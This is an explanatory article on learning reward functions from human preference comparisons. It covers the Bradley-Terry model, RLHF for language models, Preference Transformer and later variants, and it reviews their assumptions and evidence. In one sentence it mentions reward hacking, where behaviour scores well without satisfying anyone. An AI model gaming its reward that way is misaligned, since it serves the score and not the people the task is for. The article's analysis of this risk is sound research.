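# How transformers learn rewards from human preferences, and what they assume about people

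## How does a machine learn a reward from people's comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine on a task whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a scoring rule to many such picks, and the machine then practises until its behaviour scores well under that rule. Much of the early work used simulated robots and video games. The approach later became much more widely known, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it helped train ChatGPT.

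To get from picks to scores, the program needs a formula for how people choose. This formula, called the preference model, takes the scores of two clips and gives the probability that a person prefers one over the other. Most work since 2017 has used the same preference model. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) proposed another in *Preference Transformer*, built around the transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models, and there are others. These models differ in what they assume a person looks at when judging a clip. Because the clicks are the only data, two preference models applied to the same clicks can produce different scoring rules, and therefore machines that behave differently.

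### Agents, rewards and clips

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the field's vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent, the thing that acts. At each step it receives the state, here the current temperature, and takes an action, which is to turn the heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which produces the next state. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The reward is a number attached to each step, in this case 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many runs, a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

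Training maximises the return, which is the total reward over a run. Many systems discount it, which means multiplying each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Only the immediate reward counts if the factor is 0.

A segment, or clip, is a short stretch of states and actions from a run, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards in it. If the thermostat acts every five minutes, a twenty-minute segment has four steps. If the room is comfortable at three of them, the partial return is 3.

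Some tasks have rewards that are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to even begin because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. Simple approximations often lead to reward hacking, in which the behaviour scores well but satisfies nobody. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of alternatives to hand-written rewards, describes how even a standard simulated walking task has a reward that combines a bonus for staying up, a bonus for moving forward and a penalty for effort. One alternative is to infer the reward from expert demonstrations, but that requires an expert who can perform the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed body that moves nothing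 like their own. To compare two clips, a person only has to recognise better behaviour on seeing it.

### The standard preference model

Suppose now that nobody has given the thermostat a reward, and that someone who lives in the room compares pairs of twenty-minute segments instead. The program has a reward model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number, r̂. Its parameters start out arbitrary. For any segment A, adding up the network's outputs gives a partial return:

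$$R(A) = \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t)$$

The standard preference model turns two such sums into the probability that the person picks A over B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The right-hand form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If A has three comfortable steps and B has two, their partial returns under Lambert's reward are 3 and 2. The gap is 1, so the probability of picking A is 1/(1 + 1/e), or 0.73. Under the model, the person therefore picks the worse segment about one time in four. The probability of picking the better segment rises to 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.993 for a gap of 5, while equal partial returns give each segment a probability of 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare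 this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two segments' partial returns. Adding 5 to the reward of every step adds 20 to both four-step segments and leaves each probability unchanged, so the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary. The size of the difference reflects how consistently the person chooses one segment over the other. If all the rewards were multiplied by ten, the same pair of segments would have partial returns of 30 and 20, which would mean that the person almost never picks the worse one.

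Fitting works by penalising bad predictions. Write y = 1 when the person picked A, y = 0 when the person picked B, and y = 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons, is

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick B. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss. The push each comparison gives the gap R(A) − R(B) equals the label minus the predicted probability, so a pick of A widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and a pick of B narrows it with a push of 0.73. Over many similar pairs, the pushes cancel out once the predicted probabilities match how often people chose each option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that when the reward is a weighted sum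 of fixed features, the procedure reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features.

The person compares whole clips and never rates individual steps. The fit can still estimate a reward for each step because similar steps appear in many clips, and the same rewards have to explain every choice. If people keep choosing clips that contain a 69°F reading, the fit raises the reward at 69°F. Working out which steps caused the judgement of the whole clip is called credit assignment, and the standard model does it only through the sum of the clip's per-step rewards.

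### The training loop of 2017

Earlier systems had learned from comparisons, but Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the approach work with deep neural networks on far more complex tasks. Later systems kept the same basic procedure. The agent acts in its environment under the current policy, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicts. The program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the recorded runs and shows them to a person. The person can choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The program then refits the reward model to all the answers so far and uses the new version to train the agent. These steps run continuously and in parallel.

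Human time is scarce, so the choice of pairs matters. The team trained several reward models on different random samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs on which these models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They also had to choose a clip length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, and people took a while to understand very short ones. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

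To measure success, the team took standard benchmarks that come with a reward function, hid that function (the true reward) from the agent, and used it only to grade the result. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then answered a query every three to five seconds. The team also tested a scripted teacher, a program that stands in for the person and always picks the clip with more true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers per task brought the agent's performance close to that of one trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the scripted teacher's to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers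 each. In Qbert, the agent never beat the first level with human feedback, and the team suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

The more persuasive demonstration was a backflip, for which nobody had a formula to check the learned reward against. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in under an hour, and from those answers a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time.

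It mattered that the team collected comparisons throughout training and not only at the start. When they used only early comparisons on the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. As the policy changes, the agent reaches situations that no early clip contained, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses this loop, alternating between training the reward model and the policy for a simulated robot arm, but it gets the preferences from a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text, instead of a person.

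### What a transformer computes

The reward model in the formula above receives one step at a time. A transformer takes in a whole sequence at once, such as the words of a text or the states and actions of a clip, with each item represented by a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the architecture around an operation called self-attention. From each position's vector, the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it multiplies that position's query with the key of every position to get a matching score for each, and scales the scores down by a constant. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This conversion is called the softmax, and with only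 two items it is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The position's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. A transformer does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys, passes the results through a small ordinary network, and repeats the process in stacked layers, six in the original design. A weighted sum is the same whatever order its items come in, so the network also adds to each input a vector that encodes its place in the sequence.

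Preference Transformer uses both forms of self-attention, causal and bidirectional. In causal attention, each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The network enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Bidirectional attention has no such mask, so the first step of a clip can use information from the last. Causal attention suits writing text, where the later words do not exist yet, and computing a reward that an agent must receive during its run. For judging something complete, bidirectional attention is suitable.

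### Language models as the one-step case

The same scheme applies to a language model. The prompt is the state, the model's entire reply is the action, and the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. The episode usually ends after one reply, and the next prompt comes from a list that doesn't depend on that reply. Liu and colleagues describe this as a contextual bandit. A segment then has one step, so its partial return is a single reward, and the preference model compares r̂(prompt, reply A) with r̂(prompt, reply B).

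*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern. Labellers ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and each ranking gave a comparison for every pair of replies, from 6 comparisons for four replies to 36 for nine. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Lambert explains that this number usually comes from the vector at the final word-piece of the reply. With causal attention, only that position draws on the whole prompt and reply. After training a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, the team trained the policy to score highly on it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. As of late 2026, this kind of preference training is one of several stages in making a language model, alongside training on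 problems whose answers a program can check.

Language work already used transformers as reward models before Preference Transformer appeared, but there the transformer only computes the score of a reply, and the preference model is still Bradley-Terry. Kim and colleagues changed the preference model for control tasks such as walking and gripping, where a segment has many steps. The language work also treats every reply as its own episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this amounts to a discount factor of 0 in a conversation with several turns. A clarifying question therefore gets no reward for making the next answer much better.

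### What the standard model takes for granted about the person

Bradley-Terry over partial returns is a fairly specific description of how a person chooses, though it is usually presented as statistics. Using it requires six assumptions about people, none of which is obviously true.

The formula assumes that a single numerical reward lies behind all of a person's choices. Those choices must then follow one order, and the strengths of two preferences can determine a third. If a viewer picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap in reward is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the viewer must pick A over C 88% of the time. Someone looking for a flat can reasonably break this rule by preferring the cheap flat to the large one because of price, the large one to the central one because of space, and the central one to the cheap one because of the commute. *From RLHF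 to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

The reward is also assumed to be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current step's state and action. Sugar in tea is a counterexample, because the first spoonful improves the cup and the fifth ruins it, though the hand moves the same way each time. An engineer can make the assumption hold by including a count of spoonfuls in the state, but has to think of this beforehand. Christiano and colleagues did something similar on a small scale for the Atari games, where their reward model took the last four frames as input. Kim and colleagues doubt that designers can get everything relevant into the state, and add that people watch a clip in order, so early events can affect how they see later ones.

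Adding up the rewards in a clip also treats every step as counting equally. A sum can still account for a disaster that outweighs the rest of the clip, since the reward for that one step can be a very large negative number. The assumption fails when the same event matters more or less depending on what surrounds it. For example, an audience will forgive a wrong note in the middle of a sonata but remember the same wrong note in the final chord. The timing of events within the clip is also assumed not to matter. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that leaving out discounting could be read as treating the viewer as indifferent to when things happen, and that other choices would have been reasonable.

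The standard model compares clips only by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. For example, two ten-second clips might show people trying to catch a train, one walking towards the station and the other walking away from it. If the reward is −1 for every second not yet on the train, both clips have a partial return of −10, and the formula predicts that a viewer is equally likely to pick either. Nearly any viewer would pick the person heading for the station. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mainly criticise partial return for leaving out how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip. Their model scores a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones.

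The standard account assumes that people's errors are random and follow the logistic curve, so they are common when two clips are close in reward and very rare when they are far apart. Economists and psychologists know this as the Luce-Shepard choice rule, and AI researchers usually call the underlying assumption Boltzmann rationality. But a tired person will occasionally choose the wrong clip even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to allow for this by assuming a 10% chance that the answer is a coin flip, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap in reward. That correction doesn't address errors that all lean one way. For example, a labeller may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and more comparisons from the same labeller will only reinforce the mistake in the reward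 model.

Finally, the standard model fits one reward to all the labellers. If fifty of a hundred diners always prefer a hot curry and the other fifty always prefer a mild one, their pooled answers give a probability of 0.5. The fit then scores the two dishes equally, as it would for a diner with no preference, although all hundred have one. If sixty prefer the hot curry, it gets a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises the score serves it to everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, and that the resulting score depends on who took part and on the label model and loss function. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors and used their rankings to train a single reward model. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure does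 not separate careless answers from real differences of taste, and the standard model can't either, because it treats both as noise.

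## How does Preference Transformer model a person's judgement?

Preference Transformer keeps the logistic curve of the standard model and changes the score that goes into it. The reward for a step can depend on everything that has happened so far in the clip, and some steps count more than others. Kim and colleagues suspected that preference-based reinforcement learning needed so much human feedback because it usually assumed a Markovian reward and weighted every step equally.

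### The case for history and unequal weights

One of Kim and colleagues' demonstrations shows why a reward might need to depend on the past. They wanted Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward model has to track how many flips the robot has already done, and they treat that count as something a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot capture. An agent trained with their reward model learned the double backflip from 300 human comparisons. On their project page, an agent trained with a Markovian reward from the same number of comparisons struggles to land.

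Preference Transformer argues against equal weights using evidence from psychology. It cites Daniel Kahneman's work for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments, and an eye-tracking study by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues (2020), in which people playing Atari games took longer to react, and moved their eyes more, in states that could lead to a large reward or penalty. The eye-tracking evidence is indirect, because choosing the next move in a game is a different task from comparing two finished clips. Still, the study makes it plausible that a viewer's judgement of a three-second clip depends mostly on a few frames.

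### The new preference model

For a clip A with H steps, the score is a weighted sum:

$$S(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat{r}_t, \qquad \hat{r}_t = \hat{r}(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t), \qquad w_t = w(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)_t$$

The probability of a choice is the same logistic function as before, now applied to the difference S(A) − S(B).

The reward r̂ at step t depends only on the clip up to step t, while the importance weight w at step t depends on the whole clip. Suppose a robot stumbles in the first second, then either recovers or falls over. The reward for the stumble is the same in both cases, but its weight can differ. The rewards therefore need causal attention and the weights bidirectional attention.

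### From a clip to a score

The clips in Kim and colleagues' experiments are 100 steps long, or three seconds of video. Each step has a state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and an action. A linear layer turns each state and each action into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, so a clip enters the network as 200 embeddings. The network adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark its step's position in the clip. The state and action of one step get the same vector, which marks them as belonging together.

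The embeddings go into a tiny causal transformer of the GPT type, the design behind OpenAI's language models. It has one layer and four attention heads. For each step t, it outputs a vector x_t that depends only on the clip up to that step.

The next part is the preference attention layer, which Kim and colleagues designed for this purpose. Like ordinary self-attention, it computes a query, a key and a value from each x_t, but here the value is a single number, the reward r̂_t. This reward doesn't depend on later steps, because x_t contains no information about them.

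The layer then matches every query with every key, this time without a causal mask, and a softmax turns each query's matching scores into H positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by the rewards and adding up gives one output per query. The score of the clip is the average of the H outputs. Averaging the outputs has the same effect as averaging the weights first, so the importance weight of step t is

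$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \text{softmax}(q_i \cdot k_1, \ldots, q_i \cdot k_H)_t$$

A made-up clip of three steps, in which a robot walks, stumbles and walks on, shows the arithmetic:

| | Step 1 (walk) | Step 2 (stumble) | Step 3 (walk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from the query of step 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weights from the query of step 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weights from the query of step 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
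| Importance weight (column average) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.8. Under the standard model, the same rewards would add up to 0, and the two steps of walking would make up for the stumble.

Preference Transformer is trained only on the person's choices, with no labels for which moments matter. Training adjusts the rewards and the weights together until the predicted choices fit the real ones, using the same cross-entropy loss as the standard model. "Importance weight" therefore describes what the number does in the formula. Whether the weights also follow a viewer's attention is an empirical question. Training on 1,000 comparisons took under ten minutes on one graphics card.

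### A weighted average

The weights in each row of the table add up to 1, so their averages do too. In general,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \text{softmax}(q_i \cdot k_1, \ldots, q_i \cdot k_H)_t = \frac{1}{H} \cdot H = 1$$

Kim and colleagues call the score a weighted sum. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, it is also a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest reward in the clip. A step can become more important only if other steps become less so.

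If all the weights are equal, each is 1/H, and the score is the partial return divided by H. For two 100-step clips, a gap of 100 between their partial returns becomes a gap of 1 between their scores. The network can make up for this by outputting rewards 100 times as large, which gives exactly the same predicted probabilities as the standard model. For clips of equal length, Preference Transformer thus contains the standard model as a special case, up to the scale of the rewards. Kim and colleagues instead describe the special case as a Markovian reward with every weight equal to 1. Their general formula allows that, but their attention layer cannot give every step a weight of 1 in a clip longer than one step.

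The distinction matters when clips differ in length. Suppose the thermostat again gets a reward of 1 for each comfortable step. A clip of four comfortable steps has a partial return of 4 and a clip of eight has a partial return of 8, so the standard model predicts a strong preference for the longer one. Both clips have an average reward of 1, so a model with equal weights that sum to one predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either. All of Kim and colleagues' clips had 100 steps, so their experiments didn't test this case, but it would arise when comparing whole runs of different lengths.

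### What reaches the agent

Once the model fits the choices, Kim and colleagues use it to train a policy. In their main experiments, the agent learns only from a fixed collection of recorded runs, without acting in the environment. For each recorded step, they feed the network that step and the ones just before it, 100 in all, and take the reward r̂ at the last position. They don't use the importance weights here. A standard algorithm, Implicit Q-Learning, then looks for a policy with a high discounted return on these rewards.

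So the model that fits the person's choices scores behaviour by a weighted average, and the agent learns from an unweighted sum. The two can disagree. Take two clips of two steps each:

| | Rewards | Weights | Weighted score | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0.9 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Clip B | 3, 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | 6 |

A's score is 0.6 higher than B's, so the model predicts that the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. But B has the higher plain sum of rewards, so an agent that maximised the learned reward and could produce either clip would produce B, even though the model predicts that the person will probably pick A.

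The problem arises because the score depends only on the products of weights and rewards. Clip A would also score 3.6 if its steps had equal weights and their rewards were 0 and 7.2. The prediction for this pair would stay the same, but the plain sum for A would now be 7.2, and the agent would prefer A. What the agent learns therefore depends on how the fit divides credit between a step's weight and its reward, and comparing these two clips can't determine that division. The network must also fit many other clips, which somewhat limits the possible divisions.

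The example shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one happens, because the numbers are invented and a real clip has 100 steps. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the plain sum of their learned rewards ranks two clips differently from the weighted score, although anyone with their data and model could count the cases. Some evidence suggests the problem was mild. In the two clips they plot from a maze task, the learned reward rises as a four-legged robot nears the goal and drops when it flips over, so the reward alone gives sensible guidance there. Agents trained on this reward also did well on most of the paper's benchmarks. This evidence is not conclusive, because the plotted clips were chosen as illustrations, and an agent can do well on a benchmark even if training with the weights would have improved it.

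Multiplying each reward by its weight before training the agent would not be a simple fix, because a step's weight depends on the clip that contains it. A step in the middle of a long run belongs to a hundred different 100-step clips and can have a different weight in each. The weight also depends on later steps, which haven't happened yet when the agent is in the middle of a run. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights in reinforcement learning to future work, and suggest using them to weight the algorithm's updates. They also suggest using the weights to choose which clips to show people.

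The reward's dependence on history creates two smaller mismatches. First, during fitting, the reward for the fifth step of a clip depends on only five steps, and only the last step's reward depends on a full 100. When the agent learns, nearly every reward depends on a full 100 steps. Second, the policy receives only the current state, so two moments with the same state can have different rewards because of something that happened two seconds earlier.

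Kim and colleagues tried to help the policy by adding the reward predicted for the previous step to its input, but performance got worse. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's, the average score fell from 49 to 38 on the maze tasks and from 84 to 77 on the walking and hopping tasks. They attributed the drop to the learning algorithm, which its designers had tuned for ordinary Markovian inputs. Another reason may be that a single number captures very little of three seconds of history.

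### The assumptions that remain

Preference Transformer still gives each clip one number, computed without reference to the clip beside it. It therefore keeps the standard model's constraints on choice and still cannot represent a cycle like the flat-hunter's. This is a little surprising, because Kim and colleagues begin the paper by pointing out that a walking robot has to be fast, save energy and stay upright, and that it is hard to express the quality of the outcome in a single number. They use this to argue against writing rewards by hand, but their learned score is also a single number.

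The instructions for the people who compared the clips settled part of how the goals were combined. In the maze task, viewers were told to mark down a robot that had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip. If the two were nearly level, viewers were to go by the distance travelled. *MAPL* (2026), a method for teaching robots to walk, combines its goals later. Its transformer has separate outputs for speed, stability and smoothness, which are then added up using weights that an engineer sets by hand. This makes the trade-off visible and easy to change, though the agent still maximises one number.

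Preference Transformer still assumes that errors follow the logistic curve, and Kim and colleagues offer no new account of why people make them. The model also fits one reward to everybody. The experiments did little to test this assumption, because the researchers compared the clips themselves and knew the robots and tasks well. *PrefMoE* (2026) objects that transformer reward models have become better at handling sequences but still treat all the answers as coming from one consistent source, which large pools of crowdsourced answers often are not. Its own reward model uses a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised parts, to represent differing standards of judgement.

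*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes another approach to differences between people, using preferences between replies to prompts. A transformer receives a set of comparisons made by one type of person and predicts how the same type would choose in a new case. Each comparison is represented by the difference between the two replies' features, together with the person's choice. The transformer adapts to each type of person through these examples, without changing its parameters.

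### Other networks

Later researchers have also rearranged the network. Preference Transformer mixes states and actions in a single sequence, whereas *PrefMMT* (2024) treats them as two kinds of input, like sound and picture, and models how each develops over time and how the two interact. This changes how the network scores a clip, but it adds no new assumption about how people choose between scores.

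Credit assignment is harder with teams of agents. If a viewer prefers one clip of a five-robot team to another, the program has to work out which robot deserved the credit as well as when. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a cascade of transformers to model both how events unfold and how the agents cooperate. It reports large improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembles the one experts had defined.

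Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, got a less encouraging result with the same model, which they describe as a weighted sum of rewards over agents and over time. They compared its predicted reward with the true reward in one battle scenario from the video game StarCraft, and the model failed to reconstruct the true reward. The comparison covers only that scenario, and they were promoting a competing method. Still, comparing the rewards directly can reveal errors that a good game score can miss.

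They think part of the difficulty is that a team can do better in one clip even though one of its agents does worse there. Their method therefore also collects answers about which clip was better for each agent separately. It uses the fitted model to work out how much weight each agent's behaviour should get, and applies those weights while training the policy. It never gives the agents a reward, so it has no equivalent of the step where Preference Transformer drops its weights.

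In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) instead use the transformer as the policy. They train it on many tasks. For a new task, it receives a few comparisons as part of its input and chooses actions accordingly, without any change to its parameters. The comparisons can be between single actions or whole runs. In simulated navigation and robot control, the system performed about as well as similar ones that had access to the true rewards.

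Dong and colleagues stress that their learning method assumes nothing about the process behind people's preferences. But in their experiments, a program generated the answers from a hidden reward using the standard Bradley-Terry model. The results therefore show that a transformer can learn a new task from a few comparisons when the simulated person follows that model.

### Closing the gap between fitting and training

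Building importance into the reward is one way to keep it from getting lost. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, to estimate how much each state in a clip matters. They then guide the learned reward with these estimates, which therefore affect the reward the agent receives at every step.

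*PrefO2O* (2026) instead uses the score of the whole clip. At every step, the agent's reward is the score of its most recent H steps, where H is the length of the clips used in fitting. Preference Transformer slides a similar window along the run but takes only the value at the last position. Scoring the full window means the network does the same task in fitting and in computing rewards. However, one good or bad moment affects every reward until it leaves the window, including those for later actions that had nothing to do with it.

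*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap extends beyond the importance weights. Even in the standard model, the comparisons constrain only the total reward for a clip. A total of 6 over two steps could come from rewards of 3 and 3, 1 and 5, or 6 and 0, and the model would predict the same choice each time. Yet most methods, including Preference Transformer, use the fitted network to evaluate single steps, which the comparisons constrain only weakly.

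Their remedy is to never evaluate a single step. PAWS learns an advantage for each action, which measures how good the action is compared with the alternatives in the same state, later consequences included. It adds the advantages up over the clip without importance weights and fits the totals to people's choices with the logistic formula. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and all the actions in a clip get the same emphasis, in proportion to

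$$e^{A(\text{clip})/\lambda}$$

where A(clip) is the total advantage and λ controls how selective the imitation is. With λ = 1, a clip with a total of 2 gets about seven times the emphasis of a clip with a total of 0.

The most direct test kept the learned advantages and changed only how the policy used them. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons each, the policy succeeded 78% of the time when it learned from whole clips. When it learned from single steps, it succeeded 63% of the time with a transformer as the advantage model and 67% with a simpler network. In another test, Taranovic and colleagues fitted the model on 64-step clips but trained the policy on 8-step clips, which lowered success from 78% to 64%. Preference Transformer succeeded 73.5% of the time on the same ten tasks.

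The conditions favoured PAWS in two ways. First, the answers came from a program that ranked clips by a measure corresponding to the advantage, which is the quantity PAWS fits. Second, the clips came from four policies of different skill, so each clip tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues say that weighting single steps would probably work better if clips mixed good and bad actions at random.

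Ten people also made 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. At opening a door, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, against 77% for Preference Transformer. At pressing a button, all three succeeded between 55% and 57% of the time, which is too close to rank them.

None of this isolates the effect of discarding Preference Transformer's weights, because PAWS has no such weights. It avoids the mismatch by returning to a plain sum, which weights every moment in a clip equally. Taranovic and colleagues see this as a limitation for clips that mix good and bad actions. They propose learning a weight for each step in a clip, perhaps with attention, and using those weights to train the policy.

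## How strong is the evidence that Preference Transformer learns better rewards?

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested Preference Transformer by training agents on its learned rewards and scoring those agents by each task's true reward. Compared with agents trained on a standard model's rewards, these agents did far better in mazes, better at hopping, and about equally well at handling objects with a robot arm. Later studies, which tuned the standard model more carefully or collected new labels, mostly did not find the same gap. On some of these tasks, an agent can also score well after training on a reward that has little to do with the task.

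### The 2023 experiments

The tests covered three simulated domains, with four datasets of recorded runs in each. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a medium or large maze. In the locomotion tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d have to move forward without falling. In the Robosuite tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a drinks can into a bin. For each dataset, the researchers drew pairs of 100-step clips at random and chose the better clip or called a tie. They made 100 comparisons for each medium-maze dataset, 1,000 for each large-maze one, and 100 or 500 for each of the others. They reported that labelling took ten minutes or less for most datasets. That can hardly be right for the datasets with 500 comparisons, because it leaves 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips.

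They fitted three reward models to the same answers. The first was a small Markovian network with the standard preference model. The second was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries forward a summary of the past. Its rewards depend on history, but every step counts equally. The third was Preference Transformer. They then used Implicit Q-Learning to train agents offline on each learned reward and, for comparison, on the true reward. The table gives averages over eight runs. AntMaze and locomotion scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and Robosuite scores are percentage success rates.

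| | Markovian network | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robosuite | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Preference Transformer had the highest average score of the three learned rewards on nine of the twelve datasets, but its lead varied widely. It led on all four maze datasets. On one medium-maze dataset, it scored 70.1 with a standard deviation of 3.8 across the eight runs, while the Markovian network scored 31.1 with a standard deviation of 17.0.

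In locomotion, 86% of Preference Transformer's lead over the Markovian network comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, which contains the practice runs of a partly trained Hopper. The Markovian network averaged 11.6 there, with a standard deviation of 30.3. Seven runs near zero and one near 90 would give roughly those figures, so training probably collapsed in most runs. On Walker2d the three models did about equally well. In Robosuite, Preference Transformer led the Markovian network by 7 points on one cube-lifting dataset and trailed it by 4 on the other, but these differences were about the size of the standard deviations.

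The LSTM differs from Preference Transformer in both the type of network and the weighting of the steps, so comparing the two can't show how much the importance weights contributed.

Kim and colleagues also watched pairs of AntMaze runs by agents trained on different rewards, without labels identifying the agents, and picked the better run. Across 40 trials, they chose Preference Transformer's agents more often than those of either rival method. They skipped pairs in which both agents had failed equally.

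The agent learned the double backflip through a different procedure. It practised in the simulator, and the researchers answered 100 comparisons at each of three stages, 10,000 steps apart. They used a transformer with three layers instead of one. The agent with a Markovian reward failed at this task, which supports the claim that history can matter. However, the evidence is a set of videos with no success rate, and the researchers picked a task that suits their model.

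### Labels from the researchers themselves

Kim and colleagues did the clip comparisons themselves and also judged the finished agents. They argue that control tasks need expert judgement and that crowdsourced answers can be noisy, and they left a test with crowd workers to future work. All three reward models learned from the same answers, so using expert labellers doesn't by itself favour any of them.

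The written instructions may have favoured Preference Transformer. Besides the maze rule about fallen robots, labellers had to mark down a Hopper that landed unsteadily and a Walker2d that slipped, walked on one leg or was about to fall, even if it had travelled further than the one in the other clip. For the robot arm, they had to give priority to grasping the object. Under rules like these, a single moment can decide a comparison, and Kim and colleagues designed Preference Transformer for that kind of judgement. Its success with these labels is therefore weaker evidence that people judge clips the same way without such instructions.

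### Human labels and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with more true reward. Each cell below gives the score with human labels, followed by the score with the scripted teacher's labels.

| | Markovian network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 → 26.3 | 24.3 → 39.0 | 49.4 → 50.0 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 → 79.6 | 71.0 → 85.6 | 83.7 → 80.1 |
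| Robosuite | 72.8 → 77.3 | 68.7 → 73.4 | 74.7 → 77.6 |

Preference Transformer loses its advantage on locomotion, as one would expect if it helps by describing people better. The scripted teacher adds up Markovian rewards with equal weights, so the standard model already uses the right formula for the teacher's choices, and including history and importance weights doesn't make it more accurate.

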